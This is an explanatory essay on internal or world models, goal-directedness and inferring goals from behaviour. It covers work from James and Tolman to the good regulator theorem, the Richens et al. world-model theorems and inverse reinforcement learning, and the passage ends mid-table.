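# Internal models, behaviour, and inferring goals from actions

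## The claim and the comparisons that can test it

An internal model is a state inside an agent (a person, animal or machine) that carries information about the layout of the agent's surroundings, or about how they respond to action, and that the agent uses to choose what to do. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), contrasted theorists who explained behaviour by reflexes with those who thought that an organism builds up an internal representation of its universe. AI researchers now look for such states in neural networks and usually call them "world models". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term still lacks a precise definition.

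Behaviour is whatever an observer can record, namely an agent's actions and their effects. In its simplest form, the claim is that behaviour can change while the internal model stays fixed, so the two are distinct. The inference is valid, since two things cannot be identical if one can vary without the other. The premise is harder to establish, because an observer sees the behaviour change but does not see whether the model stayed fixed.

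A woman walks home from work along Mill Street every evening. One evening she finds the street closed, so she turns back to the corner, takes the canal path and gets home ten minutes late. Her method has changed, but her goal is still to get home. A method is the particular actions, body part, tool or route that an agent uses to reach an outcome on one occasion. A goal is an outcome that the agent, or whatever process shaped it, selects actions to bring about. Outcomes that the actions merely happen to have, such as her worn shoes, are not goals. Her internal model is what she knows about the streets. Her policy is the rule, however she stores it, that maps her situation to her action.

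Even this small case does not fit the claim exactly. Her policy probably did not change, because "take Mill Street if it is open and the canal path if it is not" covers both evenings. Her model did change a little, since it now includes a barrier, but the rest of it stayed the same. So the claim has to mean that the part of the model that guided the detour was already there before the street closed.

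### What might stay fixed

At least three things could have carried over from Mill Street to the canal path, and only one is a model of the surroundings.

- **A model of the surroundings.** She has something like a map of the district and can work out from it a route she has never walked.
- **A representation of the wanted outcome.** Something in her registers whether she is home yet and keeps her moving until she is. With this and no map, she could try one street after another until one of them led home.
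- **A stored pattern of action.** She has memorised "left at the bank, right at the church, over the bridge", and could carry it out on foot or on a bicycle.

All three accounts predict that she gets home if she cycles instead of walking, so that doesn't distinguish them. The closed street is a better test. If she relies on a stored pattern, she should fail to get home, unless she has a second pattern for the canal path. If she has only a wanted outcome, she should wander a good deal, and if she also has a map, she should take a prompt and fairly direct detour on the first attempt. If she moves house, she wants a different outcome but keeps the same map.

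The older literature was mostly about the wanted outcome. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo finds a way round it. The filings' path is fixed and accidents determine whether they arrive, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and he can vary his path indefinitely. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mentality. He also compared air bubbles, which would stay lodged under an upturned jar of water, with a frog, which would explore until it found the rim.

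The frog doesn't need a map to escape, since it finds the way out by searching. James also described how physiologists applied the same reasoning to a headless frog. If acid is put on its right knee, the frog wipes the spot with its right foot, and if that foot has been amputated, it often uses the left. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose. James reported this conclusion without endorsing it. A second reflex that fires when the irritation persists would seem to produce the same switch between feet.

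Albert Weiss, an American behaviourist, used raindrops to argue against the criterion, in a passage that Clark Hull quoted in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). Practically every drop eventually reaches the ocean by way of leaves, soil, brooks and rivers, and one could describe each stage as a means to that end, but nobody thinks the drop has a purpose. This is a good objection to treating "same end, different routes" as sufficient evidence of a goal. It is weaker against what James described, a change of action in response to an obstacle, because a drop caught in a hollow does not try another way out.

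Edward Tolman, an American psychologist known for his work with rats in mazes, made that response to failure part of a test. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him as the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour requires purpose and knowledge to be open to experiment. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a philosophical dissertation, states the test as a definition in which an agent acts with purpose G if and only if it "persists until" G and is "docile" with respect to G. Persistence means that when the first response does not lead to G, the agent tends to vary its responses until one does. Docility means teachability. The standard is low enough that, according to a contemporary review of Tolman's book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, experiments can show both attributes in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Tolman's distinction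 between purpose and cognition is close to the one between having a goal and having an internal model. For cognition he also required the animal's actions to be teachable with regard to where the goal lies relative to the available means, and what those means are like.

It is disputed whether Tolman thought such states existed inside the animal. The usual history credits him with discovering mental representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he meant his constructs as tools for predicting behaviour, and quotes his 1959 description of them as "merely an aid to thinking". On that reading, saying that an animal has an internal model in the sense used here, a state that is actually present and in use, claims more than Tolman did.

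How much has changed also depends on how the behaviour is described. Tolman (1922), in *A New Formula for Behaviorism*, insisted on describing behaviour as acts, such as walking, sitting or scratching, whereas his rival John Watson had defined responses as muscle contractions and gland secretions. No two walks home are quite the same behaviour by Watson's definition, but the behaviour on the two evenings is identical if it is described as "going home".

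Outcomes raise the same problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that piece, any piece, or only an end to its hunger. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects the fit between a formal description and the system described. That conclusion may be too strong, since swapping one piece of cheese for another can settle whether the mouse wants that particular piece. The swap can't settle whether the mouse wants cheese or only an end to its hunger, so a finding that "the goal stayed the same" holds only for the distinctions the experimenter tested.

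### How a model and a goal yield a policy

Suppose the model predicts an outcome M(s, a) for each action a in situation s, and the goal gives every outcome a score U. A policy that follows from the two picks the action whose predicted outcome scores highest:

π(s) = the action a that maximises U(M(s, a))

A new action can therefore come from a new situation, a new model or a new goal. If the walker goes straight past the turning to her own street, she may believe that roadworks block the far end, or she may want to buy milk. One observation is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Actions also depend on ability, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that consistently fails at a task may lack the capability rather than the goal.

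A policy also doesn't have to come from a model and a goal, since an agent could hold a list of what to do in each situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts every board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game, so they define a world model by what is inside the system, without any test of accuracy.

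Their definition is easiest to follow with one of their own examples, a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room. A camera, the function α, turns the room into an image. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity, and the later part, f₂, turns that activity into commands for the motors. Now let φ be the function that takes the real room to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The internal activity contains a world model if some function g recovers the same position from that activity:

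φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, photographing the room, running the first half of the network on the photo and reading the position from its activity gives the same answer as looking up the robot's true position on the plan. Both φ and g have to be simple. With no limit on g, almost any activity would count as containing almost any model, because g itself could do the computation. Li and colleagues add that a model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the position directly from the camera image.

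In practice, g is often a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a specific piece of information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To show use, the researcher needs an intervention, which means changing one part of the system to see what else changes. For example, the researcher could alter the position represented inside the network and check whether the robot steers differently. The definition also covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work. The walker needs to know both where the canal path is and where she will end up if she follows it.

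### Four comparisons

Each experiment or case record relevant to the claim holds some things constant while others vary. Four of these comparisons matter most, and they support different conclusions.

| Comparison | On the walk home | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, new method | She takes the canal path when Mill Street is closed | Something in her outlasts the method, whether a map, a wanted outcome or a spare routine |
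| Another agent or medium, same outcome | A delivery robot reaches her front door | The outcome does not depend on one kind of body or material |
| Same behaviour, different internal states | A neighbour walks the same route from a memorised list of turns | The behaviour does not reveal which state produced it |
| Same model, new goal | She goes directly to a pharmacy she has never visited from work | What she knows is separable from the goal it has served so far |

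The theory of computation has a counterpart to the neighbour with the memorised list, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on an AI alignment forum, uses it as an analogy. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols and moves between a limited set of states. In a deterministic automaton each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a non-deterministic one it may lead to several. Every non-deterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same output for every input, though usually with exponentially more states, so testing inputs and outputs cannot establish which kind of machine is inside. The post extends this point to goals. It calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. A program that solves mazes with good rules of thumb may behave like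 one that systematically searches the paths, but only the searching program has that structure.

A commenter on the post objected that the two maze-solvers would match in the mazes someone had tried but not in every maze, and that if they did match in every possible situation, the internal difference would be irrelevant. The first point seems right, so the next step for an experimenter is to try stranger mazes. The second is less convincing, because two systems can agree on every input and still respond differently when someone alters a part of them. If someone moves the target inside the searching program to a different square, the same search will find it, whereas the rules of thumb may need rebuilding.

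A new goal is an informative test only if the agent has had no chance to store a routine for it. Success by a new method could come from a spare routine. So could success with a familiar second goal, since an agent could store one routine for getting home and another for getting to the shops.

### The very same model, or one of the same kind

When the walker takes the canal path on Tuesday using what she learned on Monday, a particular state of her brain has persisted from one day to the next. The delivery robot that reaches her door has no state carried over from her. At most, it has a model of the same kind.

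The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) gave the standard way to say what "the same kind" could mean. He distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The level of *computational theory* covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the total is the same whatever order the goods are in and whether or not they are paid for in separate piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how the machine computes. The register might, for example, use Arabic numerals, adding the smallest digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The level of *hardware* covers the physical parts. His earlier working paper, *From Computational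 Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child who adds a column of figures from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, in very different hardware. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The child and the register would be separate instances of the same algorithm, so breaking the register would not affect the child's arithmetic. If they only reach the same correct total, we can conclude even less. They compute the same thing, but perhaps by different algorithms, since the child might have counted on her fingers.

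Marr compared systems' mistakes to find out whether they shared an algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed one algorithm in 1976 for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, and another in 1979 based on the same computational theory. Evidence about human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first. The same approach could distinguish the ways of finding the route home. If the church were demolished, the neighbour with his memorised list would miss the right turn, the walker with a map would find her way from the bridge, and a robot that steers by satellite would be unaffected until it lost its signal.

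## Whether successful behaviour requires an internal model

A neighbour who has memorised a list of turns can get home without a map. His list fails if someone demolishes a church that marks one of the turns, but he could learn a second list for that case and a third for when the river floods the bridge. With enough lists, he could handle as many surprises as someone with a map, and nobody could tell the difference just by watching him. Whether successful behaviour requires an internal model depends on how many situations such lists can cover.

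### Lookup tables, robots and trams

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written out in advance every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

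Nobody could build this machine, because there are far more sensible hour-long conversations than any physical memory could hold. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If a system that thinks and a system that searches a list could match word for word, then thinking can't consist in behaviour. By the same reasoning, having an internal model can't consist in behaviour either. The example doesn't show that any real agent behaves successfully without an internal model.

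Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, which he describes roughly as a world model, a goal and a search over possible actions. He doesn't accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because it may take an agent-like process to find the right table. Block's programmers, for instance, have to judge which conversations are sensible. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, because someone must still pick out the good one. He therefore conjectures that the architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process drew attention to it. He doubts that anyone can define the terms so that the conjecture is both true and useful.

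Even if Garrabrant's conjecture is right, the model might be outside the agent. A digger wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and natural selection produced that routine. Under the conjecture, the wasp's behaviour would be evidence of something agent-like in evolution, but an internal model, as defined here, has to be inside the agent and in use. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on an online forum, describes a spectrum from look-up tables to agents that model their surroundings and adapt. The wasp is presumably near the look-up tables, and most animals are probably somewhere between the two ends.

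The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to internal models on practical grounds. In the 1980s he built mobile robots out of simple layers of control that ran at the same time. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. None of them used a central map. Brooks said that "the world is its own best model", because a robot with working sensors can check where a chair is when it needs to know, while a stored description of the room would go out of date. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether successful systems rely on *implicit* models, which no engineer built as a separate part. Brooks's slogan is also most convincing when the relevant part of the world is in view. The woman standing at the closed end of Mill Street can't see the canal path,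 so if she heads straight for it, she must be using something she stored earlier.

The delivery robot that reaches her front door might look like better evidence, since two very different agents have achieved the same thing. This reasoning draws on Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular physical state of the brain, because an octopus can presumably be in pain and its nervous system is very unlike ours. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its role in linking injuries, other internal states and behaviour. Many materials could play that role, so pain would be multiply realisable, like the addition that the child and the cash register both perform.

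Putnam's argument starts from a state that both creatures have and concludes that the state doesn't depend on one material. The argument doesn't work in reverse. We can't infer that the woman and the robot share a state, or even that either of them has a model, from the fact that both reach the door. The robot might be following a cable under the pavement. Similarly, a steam tram and an electric tram have different machinery, but both reach the terminus because they follow rails that lead there.

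### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's well-known paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) claims to prove that success requires a model. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady against disturbances, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby wrote that engineers had so far treated making a model as optional, and that their theorem made it necessary.

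In their setup, the state of the system and the action of the regulator together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread. Suppose that on cold days a thermostat sometimes turns the heating on, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes leaves it off, which leaves the room at 12. Always doing one or the other would make the temperature more predictable. So the best regulator never produces different outcomes from the same state of the system. It might still choose at random between two heaters that have the same effect, but that would be needlessly complex. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators takes exactly one action for each state of the system, so its action is a function of that state.

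Conant and Ashby call this function a model because it maps states of the system onto states of the regulator, such as cold days onto "heating on" and mild days onto "heating off". In the terms used here, it is a policy. The proof does not show that the regulator has a state that predicts what would happen if it acted differently.

The function can also carry no information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it could assign the same action to every state. If opening a vent brings the room to 20 degrees whatever the weather, the best regulator opens the vent and leaves it open. This regulator satisfies the theorem, but we can't infer the weather from the vent's position. Predictability is also a strange standard of success, because a thermostat that holds a room at exactly 5 degrees does as well as one that holds it at 20.

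Several writers have complained that the paper's title doesn't match its theorem. John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* treats the theorem as a simple result worth knowing, but agrees that the original paper doesn't state clearly what it proves. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to a related result in control theory. He argues that both results define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one, so neither result is evidence that agents need models. This seems right about the 1970 theorem, which applies equally to a map-reader and to an open vent and so can't distinguish systems that use a model from those that don't.

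### Beliefs attributed to a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In their version, the model is not a property of the regulator alone.

The setup consists of an agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent acts, the surroundings respond and send back a sensor reading, and the agent's internal state changes. An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains all the combinations of agent and surroundings states that count as success. For a thermostat, the good set might be every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees.

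Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 20 degrees or below, "warm" at 24 or above and "in between" otherwise. The thermostat turns the heating on when it gets "cold", turns it off when it gets "warm" and otherwise leaves it alone. Now consider these combinations:

- heating on, with the room at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees
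- heating off, with the room at 21, 22, 23 or 24 degrees

Each combination on the list leads to another on the list. If the heating is on at 23 degrees, for example, the room reaches 24, the sensor reports "warm" and the heating goes off. "Heating off at 19 degrees" couldn't be on the list, because a minute later the room would be at 18. Virgo and colleagues call a list like this a *regulating set*. It must contain at least one combination and lie wholly inside the good set, and the system must never leave it. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

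The beliefs come from reading the list one internal state at a time. When the heating is on, the observer says that the thermostat "believes" the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. When it is off, the thermostat "believes" the room is between 21 and 24. These beliefs change as a perfect reasoner's would, except that the thermostat is allowed to lose information. If the heating is on and the sensor reads "warm", a perfect reasoner could work out that the room is at exactly 24 degrees, but the thermostat moves to a state that stands for anything from 21 to 24. This is still consistent because that range includes 24.

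Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. The proof is short because these beliefs are the regulating set described in another way.

That is also its weakness as evidence, because the observer picks the regulating set and there may be more than one. The same thermostat has a larger regulating set in which the heating is on between 19 and 24 degrees and off between 20 and 25. An observer who prefers that set will attribute vaguer beliefs to it. The observer also decides which part of the world is the agent and what counts as success.

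Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state and holds the door open just by being there, yet the theorem allows an observer to say that it always believes the door is open. They contrast this with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, where the attributed beliefs change with the evidence and would reflect what the detective knows. Most agents fall somewhere between the two. Virgo and colleagues can't yet measure where a given agent falls, so they don't draw Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers must begin by building a model.

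This work belongs to a research programme that tries to make the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ideas mathematical. Taking what Dennett called the *intentional stance* means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. In Dennett's view, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs, whatever is inside it. He was willing to start with thermostats. A simple thermostat could just as well control a boiler or a fish tank, so there is little reason to say that its one belief is about a room. As it gains sensors and ways of acting, fewer situations fit what it does.

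Realists about belief, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, object that beliefs are particular internal states that cause behaviour, and that predicting behaviour well is not the same as finding those states. Block's machine is an awkward case for Dennett because we could predict its side of a conversation very well by treating it as a polite and well-informed person, though nothing inside it corresponds to any one belief it seems to have. Dennett argued in his defence that the patterns in behaviour are real, and that anyone who ignores them loses the ability to predict. Virgo and colleagues agree that, although the observer chooses the interpretation, the patterns that make it possible belong to the system.

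For a thermostat, this may be a dispute about words, but for the woman walking home the difference could be tested. If she has a single stored belief that the canal path is open, changing that belief should change her route home, the directions she gives a stranger and where she walks the dog. If she has a lookup table with a separate entry for each of these, someone would have to change every entry. The realist asks whether something is stored once and used many times, and an observer who attributes beliefs to a whole pattern of behaviour has not yet addressed that question.

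### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what follows if an agent can succeed at many goals, unlike a thermostat, which has only one. Their argument doesn't require inspecting the agent's internals or assuming anything about how it learned.

Their world has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with errors within a known limit. Unlike Li and colleagues' definition for neural networks, which is about where things are now, this one is about the effects of actions.

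The agent is *goal-conditioned*, which means that it takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and then immediately turn on the dishwasher". The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to mend a machine *or* find an engineer and report the fault, and it should choose whichever is more likely to work.

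The agent's success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's by up to a fraction δ, called its *failure rate*. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. This limit on the shortfall applies to every goal up to depth n.

The trick is to set goals that amount to bets. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a garden gate with a stiff latch, and we want to know how likely the gate is to open when the robot pushes it. We offer the robot this choice:

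- flash its lamp, then push the gate ten times and have it open *at most* four times, or
- sound its horn, then push the gate ten times and have it open *more than* four times.

After its first action the robot can't favour either alternative, because it has to push the gate ten times either way. Its choice of lamp or horn therefore shows which result was more likely. We then repeat the question with five in place of four, then six and so on. If the gate really opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the chance of more than six openings is about 65 per cent, so a good agent still sounds the horn. The chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so at seven it switches to the lamp. Dividing seven by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that a push opens the gate.

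A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point, but not at just any point. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only when that bet's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the better one's. Richens and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error of the estimate, P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt at the gate takes two sub-goals, getting there and seeing what happens, and the lamp or horn adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a gate that opens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

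| Goal depth n | Attempts at the gate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 |

An estimate with an error of 0.37 is nearly useless, since a probability of 0.5 could be estimated as anything from 0.13 to 0.87. At depth 51, where the error limit is 0.11, the estimate begins to be informative. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, but if that rate holds for goals of depth 451, the limit is also 0.11.

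Rare events are an exception. If the gate opens on only one push in a hundred, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability of opening, so a competent agent could treat the gate as permanently shut. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent with a limited horizon doesn't have to learn unlikely transitions.

They also studied agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and got a negative result. An agent can perform as well as possible on every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", and its choices still put no limit on any transition probability. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing a gate is more likely to open it than kicking it, the agent pushes, whether the chances are 90 and 20 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent. So a large class of successful behaviour, including much of what reflexes do, requires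 no world model in this sense.

An agent that pursues one long-term goal is an intermediate case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* describes policies that are optimal for a single reward as finite agents with partial world models. That seems to describe most animals and machines better than an agent that can pursue any goal it is given.

The theorem covers an agent whose goals change while the world stays the same, but the closed street is a change in the world. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent which adapts to enough changes in the world must have learned a *causal* model, and the 2025 paper argues that this takes strictly more knowledge than achieving different goals in an unchanging world. Suppose a warning light and a barrier always change together. An agent can achieve any goal in that world without knowing which one controls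 the other, but it needs to know once somebody cuts the wire between them.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and then gave them either-or goals. For agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the average error in the estimated probabilities was 0.17. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more, it fell to 0.03. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which put them outside the theorem's guarantee.

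This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't test the claim that agents without built-in models acquire them. The researchers designed every agent in the experiment to learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, then recovered those models from the agents' choices alone.

### What it means for an agent to contain a model

The theorem proves that the policy determines a model. Anyone with the full policy, meaning the agent's response to every goal and history, could work out the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, with "need" in place of "contain". "Contain" is the safer verb, since "need" suggests that the agent uses the model.

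A lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. It would pass each either-or test, and we could recover the probability that the gate opens from its entries. But no part of the table would be about the gate. The information would be spread over thousands of rows, all of which would have to be rewritten if the gate changed. So the theorem does not answer Block's objection. It does add that the table must be correct, and that whatever produced it had to get the facts about the gate from somewhere. This is close to Garrabrant's conjecture, but proved, and only for a narrow class of goals.

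The size of the lookup table needed is a better argument against it than the theorem is. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, counts how fast the number of goals grows. Even in a world the size of the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ goals that offer just two alternatives of depth three. No physical agent has a table with a row for each. An agent that handles all these goals must be computing its answers from something much more compact. A store of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate, but not the only one. An agent that handles only the few goals anyone has tried could still be using a table.

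Cifuentes mainly wanted to remove the original theorem's assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. He proves similar limits on the error without either assumption, as long as the failure rate is below one half. He needs that condition because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

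He also found much simpler questions that serve the same purpose. Suppose the gate opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A good agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (34 per cent) than on one success (30 per cent), but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row (24 per cent). Those two answers place the probability between about 28 and 32 per cent.

Cifuentes's proof covers a case he calls counterintuitive, in which every state of the world looks the same to the agent. The best policy there is to make one good choice at the start, the lamp or the horn, and then move at random forever. With no time limit, random wandering will reach the gate as often as the goal requires. Such an agent "contains" an accurate model of the world, but the model affects only its first action, and the agent may achieve its goal without registering it. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty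 for taking too long could make the result false. The woman on the canal path, by contrast, impresses us by taking a sensible route, which the theorem barely tests.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent has one failure rate for everything. They prove that no imperfect agent of a certain type can keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on all goals, however deep. An agent of this type chooses its action using only the goal and its current state. It has no record of its progress, so it couldn't follow an instruction to turn left at a crossing the first time and right the second. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a universal agent with a memory. The objection is still reasonable in practice, because real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and an agent can succeed at its tasks while being completely wrong about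 parts of the world that those tasks don't involve.

Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time, such as the gate. They construct goals that depend only on that transition, and if the agent does well on them, they certify only its model of that transition. Their limit on the error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. The other comes from the agent's failures and doesn't shrink with depth; for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 it stays at about 0.03. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can confirm that an agent is right about the gate only if we already know the gate's true probability. They also prove that any model built from an agent's behaviour outside the certified transitions must differ from the real world.

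These theorems are also difficult to apply to a living agent. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that they treat the agent as a mapping from tasks to policies and recover the model by querying that mapping with different tasks. A program can return to the same starting point before each new goal, but a rat or a person can't, because they will have learned something from the previous one. The paper removes the task label and lets the agent see only its own history, so anything the agent knows about the world has to be in its memory. Such a memory is closer to an internal model in the sense used here, since it is a state inside the agent.

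*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, June 2026), a follow-up, also applies the argument to what the agent stores internally. It considers "model-free" agents, which learn only how good each action is. For each state and action, the agent stores a *Q-value*, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. According to the Bellman equation, the value of pushing the gate equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that might come next, weighted by how likely they are. (The later values usually count for a little less.) The agent normally learns the values from experience, but one can also start from the values and solve the equation for the likelihoods.

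If the push could lead to several different states, the one equation that a single reward gives isn't enough to find their likelihoods. Each further reward the agent has learned about gives another equation with the same unknown likelihoods, and with enough varied rewards only one solution remains. The number of goals matters so much because what the agent learns about each different goal adds information about the same gate.

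Richens reports that this works in practice with only a handful of rewards, in simulations that include a jointed arm called Reacher. The arm's agent had learned only to reach positions, but new policies trained entirely on the model decoded from its Q-values came close to the best possible performance on velocity goals. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 experiment because nobody had given the agent a model. However, the researchers extracted the model and trained the new policies on it, so the result shows that the Q-values contained usable information, but not that the original agent could have used it to pursue a velocity.

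All of these results also assume that the observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Inferring the goal from behaviour is a separate problem, and its usual solutions assume that the observer already knows the agent's model. Someone who sees the woman turn on to the canal path knows neither her goal nor her model. Her detour is also a single choice, about as much evidence as one flash of the robot's lamp. It rules out a memorised list that covers only Mill Street, but an observer would need to see many more choices, with different destinations and obstacles, to determine from her behaviour alone what she knows about the streets.

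## How far behaviour determines an agent's goals

Even if the observer has a complete map of the district and knows that the woman has one too, the observer still has to work out her goal from her walks. AI researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and has to infer the reward function. There are usually a great many reward functions that make a given policy the best one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all of them and offers three algorithms for choosing among them.

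### One policy, many rewards

A robot enters a corridor so narrow that it can wait but can't turn round. At the first junction, the left turn leads to a cupboard and the right turn leads to a second junction. There, the right turn leads straight to a door, and the left turn leads to the same door by a longer passage. The robot goes forward, turns right twice and leaves through the door, which ends the run. Rewards that come one step later count for 0.9 times as much. All of these reward functions make its behaviour the best possible:

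- 10 for going through the door, and nothing for anything else
- 1 each time it steers right at a junction
- −10 for going through the door, and −5 for every step that doesn't take it through the door
- nothing for anything

With the negative rewards, the robot dislikes the door but dislikes the corridor more. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, including the one the robot follows.

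Ng and Russell's condition shows how little each choice reveals. In every state, the agent's own action, followed by its usual policy, must be worth at least as much as any other action followed by its usual policy. Let x be the reward for the door and w the reward for waiting one step at the second junction. Going through the door at once is worth x, and waiting a step first is worth w + 0.9x. So when the robot doesn't wait, the observer learns only that

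w ≤ 0.1x

If the door is worth 10, the junction could be worth up to 1 per step and the robot would still leave immediately. Its other choices add similar inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. Researchers therefore add a rule for choosing one reward function. Ng and Russell favour rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. Their rule may be sensible, but it isn't evidence about what the robot wants.

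### Reward shaping

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to the best policy in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified an exact family of them. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which is 0.9 for the robot. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the door, and we choose potentials of 10 for the entrance, 0 for the first junction, 20 for the second and 0 for the door.

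| Step | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
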